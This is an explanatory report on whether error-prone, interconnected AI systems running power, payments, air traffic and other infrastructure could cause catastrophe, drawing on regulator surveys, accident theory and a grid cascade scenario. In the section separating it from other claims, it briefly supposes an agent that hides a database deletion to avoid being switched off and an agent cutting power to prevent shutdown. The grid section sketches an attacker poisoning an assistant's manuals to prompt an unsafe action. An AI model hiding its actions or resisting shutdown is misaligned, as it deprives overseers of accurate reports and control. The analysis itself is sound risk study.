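# Whether Unreliable, Interconnected AI Systems Running Infrastructure Pose a Catastrophic Risk

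## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to run electricity grids, transport networks, communications and payments. They usually work but sometimes fail. One argument in the debate over AI risk holds that this ordinary unreliability could cause a disaster once enough of these systems depend on one another, even if none of them is superintelligent or hostile. A mistake in one system would set off mistakes or stoppages in others faster than people could correct them, and people who no longer knew how to run the services by hand might not restore them in time.

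The claim concerns critical infrastructure, meaning the systems whose loss quickly harms a whole society: power, water, transport, communications, payments and hospitals. The official American definition is somewhat wider. *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, a paper from the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined, traces it to Presidential Policy Directive 21, which covers any system or asset, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly affect national security, the economy, public health or safety. Private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators, so they decide in most cases where AI is used.

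Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out a moderate version of the worry in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also depends on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telephone lines. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour as well, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. A model failure at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water. They fear that the AI boom will leave infrastructure more fragile. The claim that this would lead to catastrophe depends on further steps, any of which could turn out to be false.

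### The argument in five premises

1. AI systems make errors at some rate above zero. Repeated trials on the same kind of task measure that rate, and work on mathematical proof shows whether anyone can rule errors out altogether.
2. Companies and governments give these systems control over critical infrastructure. Surveys of operators and records of deployment can show how much control, and of what sort.
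3. The systems depend on one another, or share models, suppliers and data, so their failures do not arrive one at a time. Experiments that compare the mistakes of different models, or that set groups of AI systems to work together, bear on this.
4. A failure in one place can therefore spread to others, or strike many places at once. Accident theory and mathematical models describe the conditions under which this happens. Incident reports, and the record of recent outages, show whether it has happened.
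5. Some failures would spread faster than people could recover from them, and the loss would be catastrophic. Past collapses of infrastructure, most of which involved no AI, supply the closest evidence. Past that point there is only expert judgement.

Few people dispute that AI systems make mistakes. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that complex machine-learning models come with no performance guarantee, and concludes that even the best have not met the standard for safety-critical work. That conclusion is much stronger than the premise supports. Surgeons and water pumps come with no such guarantee either, but hospitals rely on both, with checks in place.

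The word "can" in the premise about spreading leaves open when AI systems amplify a spreading failure and when they dampen it. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), lists this among its open questions. An AI system can prevent a blackout, for example, by detecting an overheating transformer an hour before the night shift would have. The five premises cover only the failures that AI adds, not the ones it prevents, so even if all five are true, they do not show that infrastructure is more dangerous with AI than without it. The review also raises the question of when protective AI systems accidentally make matters worse, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

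The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least direct evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might destroy civilisation, accepts that shared models and infrastructure could make otherwise isolated failures correlated. It adds that this does not establish an existential outcome, and that severe disruption is much easier to show than permanent ruin.

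### Who is in control

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, reads a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the temperature again. Power grids, waterworks and railways contain many such loops, some completing a cycle in a fraction of a second and others once a day.

AI can enter a loop to different degrees. AI that advises leaves the decision and the action to a person, like a satnav that proposes a route. AI that acts under supervision does the task while a person watches and can stop it, like cruise control. AI that acts alone finishes before anyone can object; a harmless example is an email filter that deletes messages nobody ever sees. These categories blur in practice. If a tired shift crew accepts every recommendation, the AI is in effect making the decisions, and supervision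 does little good if the person has two seconds to spot a fault. OpenMined lists uses ranging from dashboards that help staff read plant data, to real-time management of electrical load, to newer tools in which several AI systems jointly support a decision. A statement that a utility "uses AI" could refer to any of these.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines, rather than only giving answers. A chatbot that tells a traveller the time of the train would become an agent if it also bought the ticket. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study of AI in finance, makes the same distinction between models that produce predictions and models that take consequential actions.

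Manual fallback is the ability of people to run a service by hand, or with simpler equipment, when the automated system is off. A shop has it if the staff can take cash and give change when the card reader fails. Written emergency procedures that no one on the current staff has practised do not count, which is why the displacement of labour that Pendleton and colleagues expect matters so much to the argument.

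### Errors and how they spread

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should over a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. A car that starts on 99 mornings out of 100 has a reliability of 99 percent per start in the weather of those mornings, but the figure may be quite different in a hard frost. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes reliability engineering as the long-term management of risk from equipment failure and says it became central to manufacturing in the years after the Second World War.

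Even a small error rate produces many errors when a system is used heavily. Suppose a system has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each task right, independently of the others. The chance that it completes 1,000 tasks without an error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. At a million tasks a day, it makes about 1,000 errors daily. Whether that matters depends on where the errors occur and who catches them, which a reliability figure doesn't measure.

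A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, such as "The lift must never move with its doors open." Engineers test the system or prove it safe against that statement. A formal proof of safety is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a system as described always satisfies a stated requirement. For the lift, it would show that no sequence of button presses can start the motor while the doors are open. The proof would cover only the lift as the engineers described it, and their description may not include a door sensor that has rusted shut.

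A cascading failure is one in which the loss of one part causes the loss of others, which cause further losses. A crash that closes a motorway can push traffic onto side roads, jamming them and stopping the buses that use them. Similarly, when a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then fail too. How far a failure spreads depends a great deal on tight coupling, which means that parts are linked with so little slack or delay that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Cars driving nose to tail at speed are tightly coupled, and a three-second gap makes them less so. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought major accidents were nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems that run for long enough. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply this view to AI in *Viewpoint*.

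Parts can also fail together without affecting one another. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier, an input or an update. After a power cut, for example, every clock radio in a house flashes midnight. Cutting links between parts or building in delay stops a cascade, but it doesn't fix a bad update that every machine has already installed. Keeping a spare helps when a part wears out, but a spare with the same flaw fails along with the original.

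A related but milder problem is correlated errors, where different AI models are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook will likewise give the same wrong answer without copying. Suppose a safety check uses two models that each miss one fault in 100. If their misses are independent, both models will miss the same fault once in 10,000 cases. If they miss exactly the same faults, that rises to one in 100, and the second model adds nothing. Real pairs of models fall somewhere between those figures, and the argument for catastrophic risk is stronger the closer they are to one in 100.

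There are several reasons to think that AI could tie failures together more closely than older software did:

- *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents belonging to rival firms, trained on overlapping data and built on similar models, might settle on similar strategies with no agreement between the firms. It treats separately the reliance of critical functions on a small number of cloud and model providers, any one of which could be a single point of failure.
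- *Expert Assessment* (2025) adds that AI connects fields that used to have little to do with one another, which gives faults new routes to travel.
- In the models of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a fleet of agents built on one shared model has a floor under its expected shortfall, the average loss in its worst cases. The floor stays where it is however many agents join the fleet.

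These are reasons to look for the effect. The last is a mathematical result, and it applies to real banks or grids only to the extent that they meet its assumptions.

### Two other claims

People often confuse this argument with two others. One is about deliberate attacks, in which a person uses AI to break into a control system or sabotage it. The other is about an AI that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people in charge of it. A blackout would look the same to the public whether a forecasting model misjudged demand, an intruder used an AI tool to open the breakers, or an agent cut the supply to keep engineers from shutting it down. But each cause requires different prevention and different evidence. A test in which an AI breaks into a simulated network is good evidence about attacks, but it provides very little evidence about how often a load-forecasting model is wrong.

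The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates these. It puts malicious use and malfunctions under different headings, and within malfunctions it treats reliability separately from loss of control. Another heading, systemic risks, has sections on labour markets and human autonomy. The report has no section on ordinary errors that spread through infrastructure, perhaps because they belong partly to reliability and partly to systemic risk.

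Popular writing mixes the claims more freely. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, Marcus (2026) blames a run of outages and attacks on faulty code that inexperienced people wrote with AI, on agents that act without regard to consequences, and on criminals and states that exploit AI. Marcus concedes that nobody really knows how much is malice and how much is incompetence. Specialists mix the claims too. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, put loss of control and cascading failures into a single sentence about agents that exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans can intervene.

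Some cases are borderline. An agent that deletes a database because that looked like the quickest way to finish its assigned task has made an ordinary error, even if the damage is terrible. If it then hides the deletion so that nobody switches it off, the case belongs with the claim about AI that has its own aims.

### How large is a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as "catastrophic." The lowest thresholds in current use come from American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (full text in AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

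New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 deaths, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version uses California's figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has since passed a law with a definition that DWT's lawyers call virtually identical in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and most of that law takes effect on the same day.

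All three laws count harm only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Ordinary malfunction doesn't count, so a model that misreads demand and blacks out a city during a heatwave falls outside the definition, however many people die. The laws also exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and a utility's forecasting software is usually trained with far fewer. The laws are therefore useful to this argument mainly for the number they supply.

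Researchers who study global catastrophes set far higher thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites two of them. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a still more severe outcome, irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilization.

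| Source of the threshold | People harmed | Money | Multiple of the 50-person figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, Illinois law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | 1 |
| Earlier RAISE Act | 100 or more dead | $1 billion in damage | 2 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million dead | $10 trillion in damage | 200,000 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 10% of humanity, about 800 million | None | 16 million |
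| Irreversible civilizational collapse | No number; the loss is permanent | None | Not comparable |

Two people could agree on every fact about AI in the power grid and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk if one defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths and the other as 10 million. At the scale used in the state laws, one error in one system might be enough, such as a signalling fault that puts two full trains on the same track, even if the failure doesn't spread to another AI system. The risk then depends on how often the systems err and whether they are used where an error can kill people.

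For a failure to kill ten million people, nearly everything in the argument would have to hold at once. The failure would have to spread across regions and sectors and last long enough for stored water, fuel and medicine to run out, and manual fallback would have to fail too. The effects of past outages on people are the natural starting point for judging how likely that is.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a path to an even larger catastrophe, in which many separate AI-related disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper also acknowledges that AI systems typically affect particular clusters of infrastructure, so disruption spreads along some paths and not others. This makes the largest catastrophes in particular less likely, since any region or sector the failure did not reach could help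 rebuild the rest.

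## Surveys and records of how much infrastructure AI controls

The argument's second premise is that companies and governments are giving AI systems control over critical infrastructure. Some of the clearest figures on this come from finance, where regulators have asked firms whether they use AI and how much they let it do.

### Banks, payments and trading

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents. Four-fifths of those 105 had deployed agents, and another 14 percent planned to within a year.

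Agents that advise were the most common kind: 80 percent of firms used agents to support decisions. But 46 percent had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish an action with little human involvement at the time. (The figures add up to more than 100 because one firm can have several kinds of agent.)

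The 46 percent matters more to the argument than the 2 percent. An agent that unlocks a customer's account whenever three conditions hold acts without anyone reviewing the individual case. The rules limit the damage if whoever wrote them anticipated the cases that arise.

So far these agents mostly do office work. Firms most often used them for general productivity and for writing code, while 16 percent used them to communicate with customers. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades. A question about AI agents doesn't cover the conventional programs that have placed orders without human approval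 for decades.

It is hard to tell whether autonomy is growing. The share of firms using any AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2026, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the survey's scope changed. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 2 percent of AI uses in the 2024 survey involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2 percent, but it is a share of firms rather than uses and covers only agents, so the match is a coincidence.

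Other surveys give much higher figures. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) describes a poll of 300 bank executives, of whom 10 percent said their banks already used autonomous AI decisions in credit or risk and 76 percent expected them at scale within five years. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. Together, these figures imply that about 58 percent of all the firms had given agents autonomy.

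| Survey | Account of it | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | Finextra | AI uses with fully autonomous decisions | 2% |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | DIGIT | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| FT Longitude, 2026 | EconoTimes | Executives reporting autonomous credit or risk decisions | 10% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | CIO Dive | Firms that give agents "autonomy" | About 58% |

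Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as "autonomy." If acting within fixed rules counts, the British figure is at least 46 percent, which is not far from 58. Who asked the questions may also matter, because firms have a reason to sound careful when answering their regulator, and SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the poll of executives, both sell AI to banks.

### Air traffic

In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that SMART predicts congestion by combining about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the national command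 centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them.

SMART therefore only makes recommendations, and several people can stop a bad one before it affects a flight. Controllers still keep aircraft apart. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explaining that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. A wrong forecast could cause delays and waste fuel, but it could cause a collision only if the controllers, the pilots and the onboard collision-avoidance equipment all failed to prevent it.

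The system has been used little so far. The FAA said that by November 10 SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That day, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They had also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training.

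SMART may also become harder to do without. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description, calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. But the agency's contract announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), places SMART inside a new flow-management system that will be the technological backbone of the command centre. SMART is meant to remove conflicts that arise because airlines and the FAA often plan from different data. A single shared forecast should reduce those conflicts, but an error in it would affect everyone who plans from it. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics wonder whether a technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the whole national airspace.

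### Grids, water, telecoms, hospitals and roads

Accounts of the other sectors tend to describe how AI is used without counting the uses. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support as the uses of AI in critical infrastructure. All of these are forms of advice. In a waterworks, for example, a model might estimate from a pump's vibrations when a bearing will fail, and a person would then decide when to replace it.

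Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand, according to *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an opinion column in HSToday. Control room staff can overrule a forecast, but only if they have a reason to doubt it. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn against taking claims of AI adoption in banking at face value. The same caution applies to the power industry, where lists of possible uses are easy to mistake for records of deployment. Conference slides by Natarajan, for example, list balancing loads and estimating the state of a local network from incomplete measurements, but don't show how many utilities use AI for either. Grids also contain a lot of automation that is not AI. A protective relay that cuts off a faulty line in a fraction of a second usually follows settings that an engineer chose in advance.

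*SoK* describes a hypothetical grid company that buys an AI assistant to help with incidents and maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, past incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired, rushed operator accepts it. An out-of-date manual could lead to the same recommendation without an attacker. In a survey, the company could still truthfully answer that a human makes the decisions.

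Security teams in telecommunications and other sectors use AI to detect intrusions faster than people can. Staff can review an alert, but if the software also blocks the suspicious traffic, they can review the block only after it has happened. Hospitals mainly use AI to help with diagnosis, and a clinician can reject its reading of a scan.

Road vehicles are the clearest exception to the pattern of AI only giving advice. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a person watches. A driverless taxi does so with nobody at the wheel, so no person could override it in the second before a collision. A mistake by one taxi normally affects one street, but a fault in software shared by a whole fleet could affect a city, though stopped taxis would do far less harm than stopped ambulances.

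### Software that AI writes

AI can also affect a system that contains no AI. Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of the program that checks a bank's outgoing payments against its records. An engineer approves the change and the bank installs it. The finished program is ordinary code, and the bank can truthfully tell a regulator that no AI runs its payments. But if the agent misunderstood how to treat payments that arrive at midnight on the last day of the month, the program will contain a mistake that has no effect until the month ends.

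The British survey suggests that this route is already common, at least in finance. Coding agents were among the most widely deployed kinds of agent, and operations and IT accounted for about 31 percent of the AI systems that firms reported. *SoK* also describes "shadow AI," the use of AI tools without approval or records, and gives writing code and troubleshooting as examples of how it might enter critical infrastructure.

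Writing code for infrastructure gives AI influence more than control. This influence is easier to manage in one respect, because engineers can test a finished program before they install it, whereas an agent in operation keeps making new decisions. Human programmers also make mistakes, and Pendleton and colleagues list faster detection of security flaws as a benefit of AI, so AI could remove more faults than it adds. A lot depends on whether reviewers can keep up, since an engineer who once checked 200 lines a day and now approves 5,000 is probably not reading most of them.

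### Dependence in both directions

AI depends on infrastructure, most visibly on the power that data centres use. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2024 McKinsey projection that worldwide data-centre demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. AI could account for around 70 percent of capacity by then.

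AI's heavy electricity use strains a grid, but it creates a loop only if the grid also depends on AI. A utility that plans its repairs with an AI tool in a distant data centre needs electricity and a working network to use the tool, and it needs the tool most when both have failed. Backup generators and a simpler version of the tool on a control-room computer help. SMART also depends on electricity and a network because it runs in the cloud, but if it went down, the FAA could return to its older planning methods as long as its staff still knew them.

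Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that AI and other critical sectors already depend on each other, so a single attack could affect several industries. The group worries mainly about attacks, but an accidental failure could spread through the same connections.

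How far a failure would spread is uncertain. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky writes that the possible consequences of failures in digital infrastructure are not well understood, and calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. There is good evidence that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, but without such a map, estimates of how strongly they do are mostly guesswork.

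### Whether safeguards are keeping up

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want operators and governments to apply established resilience practices now, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They also think the current AI boom has enough money and momentum to bear the cost.

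The comparison gives good reason to expect that adding safeguards later will be difficult. It gives less reason to expect catastrophe, because utilities have had poor internet security for about thirty years without a collapse as large as the strongest version of the argument predicts.

Figures from finance support the claim about safeguards. In the British survey, 94 percent of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. In the FT Longitude poll, 18 percent of executives said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models. Banks are among the most closely regulated companies, so a small water utility may well be further behind.

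Researchers broadly agree that operators should restrict what an AI system can reach, require human approval for some actions and keep a way to undo what it does. Sharma and Pursiainen call this bounded autonomy, and *SoK* describes a similar idea called bounded deployment. The 46 percent of British firms whose agents act within predefined rules have already adopted part of this, but predefined rules do not provide a way to undo a mistake.

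### What the surveys miss

Even the British survey is small. If the 105 firms were a random sample, two positive answers would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The survey also counts each firm once, whatever its size, although autonomous agents at two of the largest banks might pose much more danger to the payments system than agents at two small brokers. For infrastructure, a more useful measure would be the share of payments or electricity that passes through systems able to act alone.

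The surveys rely on self-reporting, and respondents don't all mean the same thing by "AI." One utility may count a forecasting program it has used since 2010, while another may count only chatbots. Managers also can't report uses they don't know about, such as an engineer pasting an alarm log into a public chatbot.

The largest gap in these surveys is probably AI that comes from suppliers. Outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that British firms rated as highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and that 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A supplier can add AI to a maintenance program in a routine update, and an operator that isn't told about it will keep answering that it uses none.

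## Accident theory and imagined scenarios

A list of the AI tools that companies use doesn't show which ones could disrupt one another. The best-known theory of how small faults combine into large accidents comes from Charles Perrow, who developed it after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, a control panel light made it appear closed, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents of this kind however carefully people run them.

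### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work, whether or not anyone designed them to. A leaking dishwasher that trips the fuse for the freezer is a small example. In a linear system, by contrast, each step mostly affects the next, as on an assembly line. The other property is tight coupling, the lack of slack between parts. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, place some familiar examples on Perrow's chart:

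| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Most manufacturing | Rail transport |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, there is time to find a replacement. A train cannot stop quickly, but its interactions are predictable enough for engineers to write rules and install signals in advance. In a nuclear plant, a fault may puzzle the operators and spread before they understand it.

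Perrow thought that good management could not keep a system safe in the long run if it was both complex and tightly coupled. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) explains his reasoning. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because its steps must follow one another exactly and there is little room to improvise. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and decide for themselves. In Perrow's view, no organisation can meet both needs, because it cannot be centralised and decentralised at once.

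Testing offers limited protection because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test every part, and perhaps every pair, but some combinations will first occur when the system is in use.

Adding a backup doesn't always help either. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rocket had a second O-ring, a rubber seal, behind the first, but both were vulnerable to cold and both failed in the 1986 launch. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add that the backup made managers overconfident, which contributed to the decision to launch. Safety devices also bring new parts and procedures that can go wrong. Perrow's example is Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

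### Three AI systems on one grid

A particular case makes the theory easier to judge. Suppose a grid operator's AI forecasts demand, schedules power stations and sets a price every five minutes. A utility's AI switches off up to 200 megawatts of car chargers and water heaters when the price is high. A data-centre company's AI responds to the same price by moving up to 300 megawatts of computing to another region. Each company has tested its own system and found that it works.

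1. On a hot afternoon, a faulty temperature sensor leads the grid AI to forecast a shortage that isn't coming, and it raises the price.
2. The other two systems respond within minutes. Demand falls by 500 megawatts.
3. The grid AI has no data on why demand fell. It lowers its forecast for the evening, lets a gas plant shut down and cuts the price.
4. At the lower price, the chargers, heaters and computers all return together. Demand is now 500 megawatts above the forecast, and the gas plant needs several hours to restart.

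A false shortage has led to a real one. The complexity comes from a connection through the price, which doesn't appear on any wiring diagram. The coupling comes from the five-minute cycle and the slow restart. At step 3, staff would see a welcome fall in demand on a hot day and might have no reason to intervene.

A safeguard could make things worse. If the data centre switches to its own generators whenever the voltage dips, it protects its computers but removes 300 megawatts of demand from the grid in about a second. This creates a sudden surplus of power just as the grid's operators are dealing with a shortage.

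Even so, this probably wouldn't cause a blackout. Grids normally hold enough reserve to survive the loss of their largest power station, which may supply 1,000 megawatts or more. The error would cost money, but it would be dangerous only if reserves were already low. The companies could also break the loop easily by bringing the load back gradually over an hour, or by telling the grid AI how much load is waiting to return.

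### Coupling as a design choice

Leveson and colleagues' criticism of Perrow centers on the point that engineers can often loosen a system in this way. They object that he gave each industry a single place on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

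Accident records also fit the chart badly. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but commercial flights rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, although Leveson and colleagues point out that many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Part of the reason is that complexity does not measure hazard, since a toy factory could be as complex as a refinery without being able to explode.

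Their other criticism, which applies directly to AI, is that Perrow, like many of his opponents, assumed that accidents begin when a part fails. The Mars Polar Lander crashed with every part working as specified. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded during the descent, the software registered the signal as a landing, and the engines shut down. Similarly, the only broken part in the grid example was a temperature sensor. More accurate AI would therefore prevent only some accidents. But a system of unreliable parts can also be safe if their failures cannot create a hazard, so the argument's first premise, that AI makes errors, does very little by itself to establish whether a system is safe.

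### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff there paid close attention to small signs of failure and were reluctant to accept simple explanations. In a crisis, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

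These researchers thought they had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Managers set the principles centrally, and people on the spot make the decisions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

Letting people abort a landing on their own judgment works on an aircraft carrier partly because there is little traffic around it, so aborting is almost always safe. At busy airports, Leveson and colleagues describe pilots who broke off a landing and came too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. A power grid is more like the airport. Cutting power to a district may protect a transformer, but it also stops the district's water pumps. An operator or AI with only local information can't always tell which action is safe.

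The organisations in these studies had other advantages that AI users lack. Their staff understood the technology almost completely, whereas nobody can fully explain a large model's outputs. Their technology also changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. By contrast, the FAA decided to take SMART nationwide within two months of its launch, and suppliers of language models may replace a model several times a year.

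The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the practices caused those records. Some of the practices are worth copying anyway. A utility that regularly makes its staff run a shift without AI will find out whether its manual fallback works, whichever theory is right.

### Whether either theory can be refuted

Silvast and Kelman conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (2013) that Perrow's theory apparently can't be disproved. However long a system runs without a normal accident, one could still happen tomorrow. Analysts can also draw a system's boundary so that an event does or doesn't count as a normal accident. In the grid example, an analyst who studies only the grid will see an outside disturbance, while one who includes the electricity market will see parts of a single system interacting.

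Perrow's own definition also makes it hard to tell which accidents his theory covers. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Bianchi and colleagues, however, write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. A theory with such unclear scope doesn't make very sharp predictions. Investigators can find some management failure behind almost any disaster, so a strict reading of the definition might leave hardly any normal accidents.

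Perrow also conceded, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. The rival theory has a similar weakness, since an organisation that suffers a disaster can just be reclassified as no longer "highly reliable."

Silvast and Kelman would still teach Perrow's theory, because societies keep building systems as though it were false. A more modest version could be tested by checking whether, among systems with similar hazards, those with more complex interactions and tighter coupling have more accidents. Researchers would have to measure both properties from the designs before looking at the accident records.

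The modest version also allows that systems can be made safer. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that Perrow insisted complexity and coupling don't depend on how long a system has been operating. If so, experience alone would not make a grid full of AI safer, but redesign could. Perrow preferred splitting systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Modules don't protect against common-cause failure, though, such as when a flaw in a forecasting model affects every utility that uses it.

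### Perrow's theory and language models

Bianchi and colleagues applied the theory to AI in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. They judged AI systems to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and it has. AI agents now routinely call on other models and act on the results.

Their evidence for complexity is mixed. They cite the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. That size makes the model hard to understand, but a huge model that only sorts holiday photos can't interact with much. Their example of machine translation is more convincing. Older translation programs worked in stages, and engineers could check the result of each stage before errors spread to the next. A modern system does the whole job in one network, without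 those checkpoints.

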